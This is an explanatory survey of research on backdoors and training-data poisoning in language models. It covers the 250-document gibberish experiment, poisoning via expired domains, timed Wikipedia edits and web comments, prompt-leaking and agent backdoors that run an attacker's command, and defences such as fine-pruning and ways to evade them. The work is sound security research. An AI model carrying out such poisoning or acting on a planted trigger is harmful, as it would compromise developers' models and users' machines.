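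Some evidence suggests a backdoor can also survive when the victim's task is unrelated to the attacker's. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes a language model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever deployed it. The researchers planted the backdoor with programming data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, a difference too small to make the victim suspicious.

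Laboratory fine-tuning is fairly close to what a small team does with a downloaded model, since the team may have only a few thousand examples and use standard settings. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in models that carry out tasks with software tools survived training on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. However, the attacker had poisoned 25% or 50% of the original training data, which is possible for a model's publisher but not for someone who can slip in only a few examples. Companies with more data may train for much longer, and careful users try several learning rates. In Kurita and colleagues' experiment, a higher learning rate and smaller batches cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 63% or less.

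The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of attack. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) uses a particular person's voice as the trigger. In Whisper, a speech-recognition model, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 0% and 2.3%, even when the data did not include that person's voice. In a version of Qwen2.5 that accepts speech, fine-tuning on one of the same datasets lowered the rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

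## Can a few web pages put a backdoor into a language model?

A few hundred poisoned documents can put a simple backdoor into a language model of modest size. In 2025, researchers added 250 of them to the training text of models with up to 13 billion weights, and the models learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers placed the documents in the training set themselves, but an attacker on the open web would have to get them past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the training that turns the model into a chatbot.

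Planting a backdoor through web pages applies the BadNets attack to text. The trigger is a string of characters instead of a sticker, and the result is an unwanted continuation, such as nonsense after an odd phrase, instead of a wrong label. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' paper ran the training and could adjust it until the backdoor worked, but someone who publishes a web page can only supply text.

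### How web text reaches a training set

Developers take most of their pretraining text from crawls, which are automated copies of large parts of the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes new ones regularly. Developers extract the text from each page, filter out pages that look like junk or are in the wrong language, and remove duplicates. To poison the training data, an attacker needs to control some of a page's text when the crawler copies it.

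Most earlier research assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways to do it.

The first attack uses expired domains. Some collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, partly because of size and copyright, so each user has to download the images. If a domain on the list has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their servers returned only error messages. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabeled a particular picture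 60% of the time, giving it the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether an image has changed. Checking them stops the attack but also discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites resize and re-encode images.

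The second method matters more for language models. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot taken before the correction preserves the bad edit. The snapshot process went through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach each one. They made no edits themselves, but calculated from records of past corrections that well-timed edits would get into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They expected edit limits and bans to keep any real attacker well below these levels. To make the attack harder, Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections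 before releasing it.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used the 6.5% to estimate how much of a whole training set an attacker could poison. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an openly documented language model, so the share is

0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028

or about 0.28%, which the paper gives as 0.27%. This is an upper limit for an attacker who edits every article, and it counts all the text in a successfully edited article as poison. It also depends on the training set. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. A share of documents is not the same as a share of text, but 6.5% of 0.067% is just 0.004%.

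But these shares hardly matter if an attacker needs a fixed number of documents. At a success rate of 6.5%, about 3,850 edits would leave 250 of them in the snapshot.

### The 250-document experiment

Zhang and colleagues had mostly assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. Few attackers could plant that much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

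The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which makes eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

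Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, they used perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict. If a model assigns probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_T to the T tokens of a text, then

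perplexity = exp(−(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_T) / T)

The group had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, the level at which the text had visibly broken down. A perplexity of 50 means the typical token had a probability of about 1 in 50.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 500-document attack also worked at every size, but 100 documents were not enough, so the threshold for this attack lies between 100 and 250. The backdoor appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

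The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model read 260 billion tokens in all, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times the share for the largest model. If the share determined success, the attack should have been much weaker in the largest model.

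Average perplexity measures the attack's success less directly than an attack success rate does, because a large increase on some passages could hide failures on others. The researchers chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining. They could not have tested a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, for example, until the model had learned to refuse them.

### German text and fine-tuning

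Gibberish may also be unusually easy to teach, since almost any sequence of random tokens counts as gibberish. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied how often poisoned batches appeared and how many poisoned examples each one contained.

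For a given number of poisoned examples per batch, success again depended on how many the model had seen in total, regardless of whether they came in every batch or every fifth batch. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely caused the switch to German. In another test, the group took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches. All three had learned the backdoor well after four of these batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had little effect.

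These tests support the idea that the count matters, but they don't confirm the figure of 250. Each Pythia batch held 1,024 examples, so four poisoned batches contained about 4,100.

The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they were packed into the same batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that it has to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples produce only one update if they share a batch, but a hundred updates if they are all in different batches, and each update can build on the ones before. A web attacker gets this advantage automatically, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge training set will almost all land in different batches.

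The group found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they could vary the amount of clean data much more widely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, to answer harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. They summarised the results with the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

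where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact formula means little, since the researchers warn that others would fit the data about as well, but any good fit would have to show the same weak dependence on n.

The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to succeed more than 80% of the time. With the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number needed from 90 to 20, so no single number can hold for every training run.

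Someone who only publishes web pages could not carry out these fine-tuning attacks, because developers usually write or buy their fine-tuning data. An attacker would need access to that data, perhaps by working for a contractor.

### Why the count might matter more than the share

A rough calculation suggests why extra clean data does so little to protect a model. Suppose each training step averages the gradients of B examples and multiplies the result by the learning rate η. One poisoned example with gradient g_b then changes the weights by −(η/B)·g_b. If g_b stays roughly the same, n poisoned examples change them by

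−n · (η/B) · g_b

This expression does not include the amount of clean data. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it may do little to undo this change, as in the sign classifier with a single score.

The calculation oversimplifies by predicting that a hundred poisoned examples have the same effect in one batch as they do spread over a hundred batches. In fact, g_b changes as the model learns. The usual training methods for language models also rescale each update, so a batch with a hundred poisoned examples doesn't move the weights a hundred times as far as a batch with one.

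Both η and B appear in the expression, and developers often choose different values for larger models. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. The constant count across model sizes could therefore be partly a coincidence of several effects cancelling out. The runs on half and twice the usual data are better evidence because they kept the model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

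The number of poisoned documents needed must also start to rise at some point if the model forgets part of the backdoor between poisoned documents. In the largest model, the 250 documents were on average about a billion tokens apart, and the attack still worked. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, they would be 40 billion apart, and Souly and colleagues did not test gaps that long.

### Can 250 pages corrupt any model?

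Popular accounts of the experiment often claim much more than it showed. AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI* claims that 250 documents can "permanently corrupt any AI model". ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* makes the milder claim that 250 tampered documents can put a backdoor in a large language model. This is true of the models in the study, but it leaves out what the backdoor did.

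The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, described the backdoors as simple ones for "low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish is a nuisance, but Zhang and colleagues point out that website owners could even benefit from it by putting the trigger on a page to stop chatbots from using its contents. Anthropic also said it did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned* quotes this passage in reply to the more alarmed readings.

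The study doesn't support "permanently". Its 72 models had no post-training, and in the group's smaller tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. "Any" is also an extrapolation, because the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights.

The best evidence on more harmful behaviour comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers planted a backdoor in models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The trigger made the model download a program from the attacker's website and run it, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then put them through full, clean post-training before testing them.

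In one version, the trigger was an ordinary file path that contained a certain company's name. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in the text that accompanied a task, the success rate in the largest model was only 10.5%. Models trained without the poisoned data never produced the command.

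So an attacker can plant a dangerous backdoor through pretraining data, and within this range larger models were more vulnerable. But the attack took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that 0.0005% of their data is 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is about 500,000. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of requests.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that made all of Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. The comparison isn't exact, since Hu and colleagues tested after post-training and tried the smallest amounts of poisoned data in a single run with the weaker trigger. But it suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what the backdoor has to do.

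### What data filters remove

Souly and colleagues put every poisoned document directly into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how many would get there if an attacker posted them as comments under articles and blog posts. They simulated this by taking pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replacing existing comments with short poisoned ones and running the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3.

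The table follows a million crawled pages through the process.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

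About 0.13% of pages remain after all these steps, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to post on only about 6,300. The 190,000 estimate may be too low, because the 3.4% includes sites that restrict who can comment. In a related count by the same group, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those, they would have to try more than 800,000 pages in total.

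The filters did little to separate poisoned pages from clean ones. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments. When a filter scores a whole page, the score depends mostly on the article, so a short comment underneath hardly changes it. This probably also explains why it helped little to have an AI model repeatedly rewrite the comments to get past the filters.

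However, 250 poisoned comments contain much less poison than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough for a backdoor. Longer stretches of random characters would be more effective but also easier to catch. Zhang and colleagues expected that filters for improbable text might detect gibberish, while poison in fluent English would probably pass.

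Some developers now have an AI model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which removes far more poison than filtering does. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, and the gibberish attack survived on only 1.2% of them. In poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time, and the text can't create a backdoor without its trigger.

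Plain claims, such as that one company's aircraft are better than another's, survived rewriting 65% of the time. These claims can bias a model without a trigger, so they are not backdoors. When they made up 0.001% of the training text for a model with 1.3 billion weights, the model's preference for the favoured company before post-training rose from 52.5% to 63.7%.

Developers could also remove comments before extracting the text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Some outside content never enters the crawl. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code.

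Quality filters have similar limits when applied to fine-tuning data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that such filters removed many openly harmful examples but often kept malicious ones that looked harmless.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of these experiments followed a poisoned page from the live web into a finished model. Carlini and colleagues served no poisoned images, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, and the three groups that pretrained backdoored language models put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. Each step seems feasible, but that the whole attack would work is inferred from separate results.

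Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to attack two image datasets. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one in the smaller dataset, owned by a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M. The search dates from 2022 and covered only images, so it is weak evidence about text or later years.

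TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to poison training data and hope to make chatbots useless. A backdoor would be a poor tool for this, because a backdoored model works normally for everyone who doesn't use the trigger.

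## Do backdoors from pretraining survive the training that makes a chatbot?

Some backdoors from pretraining do survive. In the first direct test, from 2024, a backdoor that made models write gibberish survived post-training almost intact, but one meant to make them answer harmful requests did not. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which made models run an attacker's command, also survived. No single explanation fits all the results, but the behaviour the attacker wants and the way the model learns the trigger both seem to matter.

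### What post-training changes

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. If its input is a question, it may produce an answer or a list of similar questions. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good replies to sample requests. Preference training follows. The developer takes two replies to the same request, one better than the other, and trains the model to favour the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

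−ln σ(β[ln(p(better)/p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse)/p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives a reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

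A developer who turns a pretrained model into a chatbot is in much the same position as the BadNets victim who retrained a network for American traffic signs on Swedish ones. But unlike that retraining, post-training may change every weight, including those that detect the trigger, and it keeps the model's output layer.

### The first direct test

Zhang and colleagues trained OLMo models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, and imitated conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers wrote these conversations in the formats of five other chatbots, because an attacker would not know which format the developer's chatbot would use.

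The researchers post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, using the same clean data for both. One dataset was for teaching helpfulness, and another contained safe replies to harmful requests. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. Even a small effect could meet this definition, so the individual results are more informative than the label. They trained separate models for each of four attack goals.

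The first goal was to make the poisoned models reply with gibberish to prompts containing the trigger. After post-training, they did so for as many as 100% of the test prompts. A reply counted as gibberish if a separate language model gave it a perplexity above 100. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as clean ones.

In the prompt-leaking attack, the trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which can contain confidential instructions. The researchers measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the same order in the reply, and took the highest score from ten replies. Clean models also leak their prompts if asked cleverly enough, so the baseline was a clean model given a handwritten request for its prompt. The backdoor exposed slightly less of the prompt than this request did in the smallest model, and more in the larger ones. The backdoor therefore survived,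 but an attacker gained less from it than the raw leakage scores suggest.

The third backdoor was meant to override refusals. Each poisoned conversation contained a harmful request, the trigger and a harmful answer. After post-training, tests with a safety classifier showed no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. But the trigger often made their replies incoherent, much as the sticker still caused errors on Swedish signs.

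The fourth attack taught the models false or biased beliefs, for example that one company's printers are better than another's. The researchers used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, then tested the models with new wordings of the same questions. The bias survived post-training, but it needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The paper's headline result is that three of four attacks persisted, but if only backdoors are counted, two of three did.

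### A million tokens of poison

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. Poisoning 0.01% of the training text worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%. The attack still clearly survived post-training at 0.001% (a million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

The 250 documents that put a gibberish backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so it is uncertain whether that backdoor would survive post-training. Zhang's poison may also have been more likely to survive because it looked like the conversations in which the researchers later tested it, whereas the 250 documents placed the trigger in ordinary text.

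Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document experiment, state that they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Later researchers sometimes miss this. Hu and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

### More clean text

Post-training gives a model more clean data and teaches it new behaviour. Researchers can isolate the effect of the extra data by continuing pretraining on clean text.

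Souly and colleagues did this with the Pythia model that they had taught to switch from English to German. They mixed in the poison in three ways and trained until the trigger worked nearly every time. Then they trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell slowly, and its speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. The researchers did not conclude which kind of mixture lasts longest because they had only three to compare.

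In another run, the model trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then on the roughly 1,000 clean batches left in the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 100 to 1,000 batches weakened it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make a tester less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

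In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B by continuing its pretraining on partly poisoned text. As a control for their method of removing backdoors, they trained the model on text without triggers, and the backdoors' success rates did not change. But this control lasted only 20 batches, or about 84 million tokens, which is roughly a fortieth of the clean text in Souly and colleagues' test, so it does not show whether the backdoors would survive much longer training.

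The largest models in these experiments come from *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English language models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Their developers deliberately added two harmless backdoors to the pretraining text so that other researchers could study them. One trigger switches the model from English to French and the other from English to German. The pretraining text included 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, each used once. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test documents on which the trigger worked.

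| Weights | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| 8 billion | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| 24 billion | 99.3 | 99.0 |

These results show that a model can learn a backdoor even when it trains on trillions of tokens. They do not show that 250 documents would be enough at that scale, because each trigger had about 100 times that many examples. The poisoned examples also appeared throughout pretraining, on average every 80 to 160 million tokens, so the models never trained for long without seeing one. The test measured how the models continued web documents, not how a chatbot made from them would behave.

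### Tests on agents

Two papers from October 2026 studied what happens to backdoors during the post-training of agents, which are models that issue commands to a computer. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, while *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* planted the backdoor by fine-tuning existing models. In the second paper, a comment in code made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then trained the agents on clean software tasks, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

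The table shows attack success rates as percentages. The first two rows are from Hu and colleagues' largest model, and there an attack counts as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. In the other rows, each attack gets only one attempt.

| Where the attacker planted the backdoor | Weights | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
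|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, file-path trigger | 4 billion | low | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Pretraining, rare-string trigger | 4 billion | low | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 billion | 100 | 8 | not used | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 7 billion | 100 | 20 | not used | 20 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 billion | 100 | 7 | not used | 8 |

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate rose during supervised fine-tuning. They explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Once clean training had taught it that format, it could act on what it had learned about the trigger. A developer who tested only the pretrained model might therefore miss the backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%.

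The gap between 92.7% and 20% may be smaller than it looks. If an attack works at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests, its average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as about 8%. The 32-attempt figure still matters for an agent that encounters the trigger many times, because the attacker may need to succeed only once.

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor that the attacker had planted by fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then left the rest almost unchanged. *Malice in Agentland* had reported the same about reinforcement learning. The small changes in the last three rows mean little, because each figure comes from 100 test cases. In one variation, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's successes in the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6 cases to 12 during reinforcement learning. The paper does not establish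 why this happened or whether it would happen again.

### Why safety training removes some backdoors and not others

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result on refusals with another 2024 study, which inserted backdoors by fine-tuning and reported that safety training did not remove them. They suggest that a backdoor learned in pretraining may behave differently from one added afterwards. The stage at which a backdoor is learned cannot be the whole explanation, because in Hu and colleagues' results and the password experiment, a backdoor from fine-tuning lost most of its effect, while one from pretraining worked well after every stage.

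Bouger and colleagues also found that removing a backdoor from one training stage can weaken backdoors from another. They added new backdoors to the Gaperon models, which already had the two from pretraining. Training a model to ignore one of the original language triggers weakened a later backdoor that made it write in lower case. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the language ones. The model may therefore store backdoors from different stages in overlapping ways.

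The stage at which a backdoor is planted may still matter for refusals, because it affects what the model can learn from the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model normally continues a harmful request with harmful text. In pretraining, a harmful answer is therefore about as predictable without the trigger as with it, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn the connection. Turner and colleagues' attack with correctly labelled images had the same weakness.

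Fine-tuning can make the trigger much more informative. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 to stop it refusing harmful requests, they paired each request that had the trigger and was answered with one that had no trigger and was refused, so the trigger was the only cue to which kind of reply to give. The poisoned conversations used by Zhang and colleagues had no such contrast, so their models may never have learned a strong backdoor for safety training to remove. Zhang and colleagues could not check this before post-training, but the incoherent replies show that the models had learned something about the trigger.

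Another explanation Zhang and colleagues offer is that their models were not capable enough. They trained the models on about 5% as much text as was used for the original OLMo models. Across eight benchmarks, their 7-billion-weight model averaged 51%, compared with 63% for the original. A coherent answer to a harmful request is harder to produce than random characters or a copy of the prompt, so a weak model might learn to respond unusually to the trigger without being able to write such an answer.

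Other experiments are consistent with this but do not settle it. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the gibberish and prompt-leaking attacks in a model with about 1.5 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens. The trigger again made the model leak much more of its prompt. But this test came before safety training, so it confirms only that models can learn these simple backdoors. Hu and colleagues' command was also simple, a fixed string that the model could memorise. A better test would repeat the attack on refusals in a fully trained model.

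### When the lesson contradicts the backdoor

Post-training may also remove a backdoor by teaching the opposite behaviour. Safety data pair many harmful requests with refusals, but a backdoor that disables refusals must make the model answer the same kind of request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis of this conflict. When the trigger was simple, the model's internal activity still depended mostly on the harmful request, so training on safe replies also overwrote the model's response to the trigger.

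Souly and colleagues found that such training can work quickly. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained their backdoored models to answer German questions in English. None of these examples needed to contain the trigger. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, whereas well over a million sequences of ordinary clean text had weakened the backdoor only slowly. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed, but the gap is very large.

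This was still an easy version of safety training, because the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German and could choose examples that discouraged German responses. A real developer does not know what an attacker has planted. Normal post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but a developer has no particular reason to teach it not to run one specific command.

Conflict with post-training does not fully explain which backdoors survive. Every good reply in post-training teaches the model to write coherently, which contradicts a gibberish backdoor, yet that backdoor survived best. A backdoor can also fade without being contradicted. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 learned the backdoor against refusals at the start of fine-tuning and then trained only on harmless requests. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero. In experiments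 described in the survey, one round of safety training nearly disabled a backdoor with one kind of trigger, but a backdoor with another kind still worked after several rounds.

The form of the poisoned text also matters. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitated conversations with documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. In their largest model, after all post-training, the attack using imitated conversations succeeded 3.2% of the time with the file-path trigger and 0% with the rare string. The attack using factual statements succeeded 92.7% of the time with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. The researchers suggest that training on clean conversations replaces a learned pattern of replies but does not correct a false belief, which the model can apply in a new format.

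That would fit with how the false beliefs survived in Zhang and colleagues' models. But their gibberish backdoor also came from imitated conversations, and it survived almost completely. Perhaps a very simple behaviour can survive whether the model learns it from imitated conversations or as a fact, while a more specific one survives only if the model learns it as a fact. Neither group tested this.

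### Does size make backdoors more persistent?

Larger models seem to learn some backdoors better, as the Gaperon results suggest, but the evidence is mixed on whether backdoors also persist better in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate after post-training rose with model size. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trend for prompt leaking but no clear pattern for their other attacks. In the password experiment, the 7-billion-weight model kept more of the backdoor than the smaller or the larger one.

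In each of these comparisons, the models differed in more than size. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, about 166 tokens per weight for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Their larger models were therefore further from fully trained, which could have hidden an effect of size. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on 100 billion tokens, but their largest still received 25 per weight. In the password experiment, the 30-billion-weight model belonged to a newer generation than the other two and used only about 3 billion of its weights for each token.

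The largest model followed from poisoned pretraining to a finished chatbot in these studies had 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which still work at the end. The developers of the Apertus models prepared such a test by putting 50 harmless poisoned conversations into the pretraining data, each twice, to study whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training (*Apertus*, 2025).

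## Can a backdoor be removed on purpose?

Defenders can deliberately remove many backdoors, often with little loss of clean accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor only as a side effect, but a defender can choose which neurons to delete, how fast to train and which examples to use. However, researchers confirm a removal by testing the model with the trigger, which a real user does not have.

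### Deleting the quiet neurons

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their sign network that responded to the sticker and stayed quiet on clean signs. Two of them later helped to build a defence on this finding. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, describe four steps:

1. Run clean validation data through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
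2. Delete neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning, as the deletion of neurons is known, removes the silent neurons that fine-tuning on clean data can't change.

The group rebuilt three earlier attacks. Sunglasses made a face recogniser identify the wearer as a person the attacker had chosen, a background noise made a speech recogniser label each digit as the next one up, and a yellow note made a sign detector misclassify signs, with no particular wrong answer as the target. The group first tried pruning without fine-tuning and allowed clean accuracy to drop by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. These rates dropped sharply only after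 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, but clean accuracy had hardly changed by then.

An attacker who expects pruning can defeat it. They train a clean network, delete the neurons that are inactive on clean data, and train the backdoor into the remaining neurons. Then they restore the deleted neurons, with lower biases so that they stay inactive on clean data. A defender who prunes inactive neurons removes these first, and the backdoor survives. In the face recognition network, pruning disabled the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

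But this trick forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate, and fine-tuning can change those neurons. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for the original attacks and the ones designed to resist pruning.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Resists pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
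| Speech | Original | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| | Resists pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Signs | Original | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| | Resists pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and in the sign network it rose.

The sign results look worse partly because Liu and colleagues measured success there as the share of clean accuracy that the sticker removes. By that measure, the sticker would have a success rate of about 9% even on the BadNets paper's network without a backdoor. If the two networks are comparable, the backdoor accounts for about 20 of the remaining 28.8 points.

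The group did not claim their defence would stop every attack. An attacker might find weights from which clean training leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. P-Trojan later came close to this in language models.

### Raising the learning rate

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, left out the pruning and used "super-fine-tuning", in which the learning rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After ten passes through the data, the peaks drop to 0.001. The high rates change the weights enough to break the backdoor, and the low rates let the network recover its clean accuracy. Min and colleagues raised the rate without this recovery phase, and their models lost too much accuracy.

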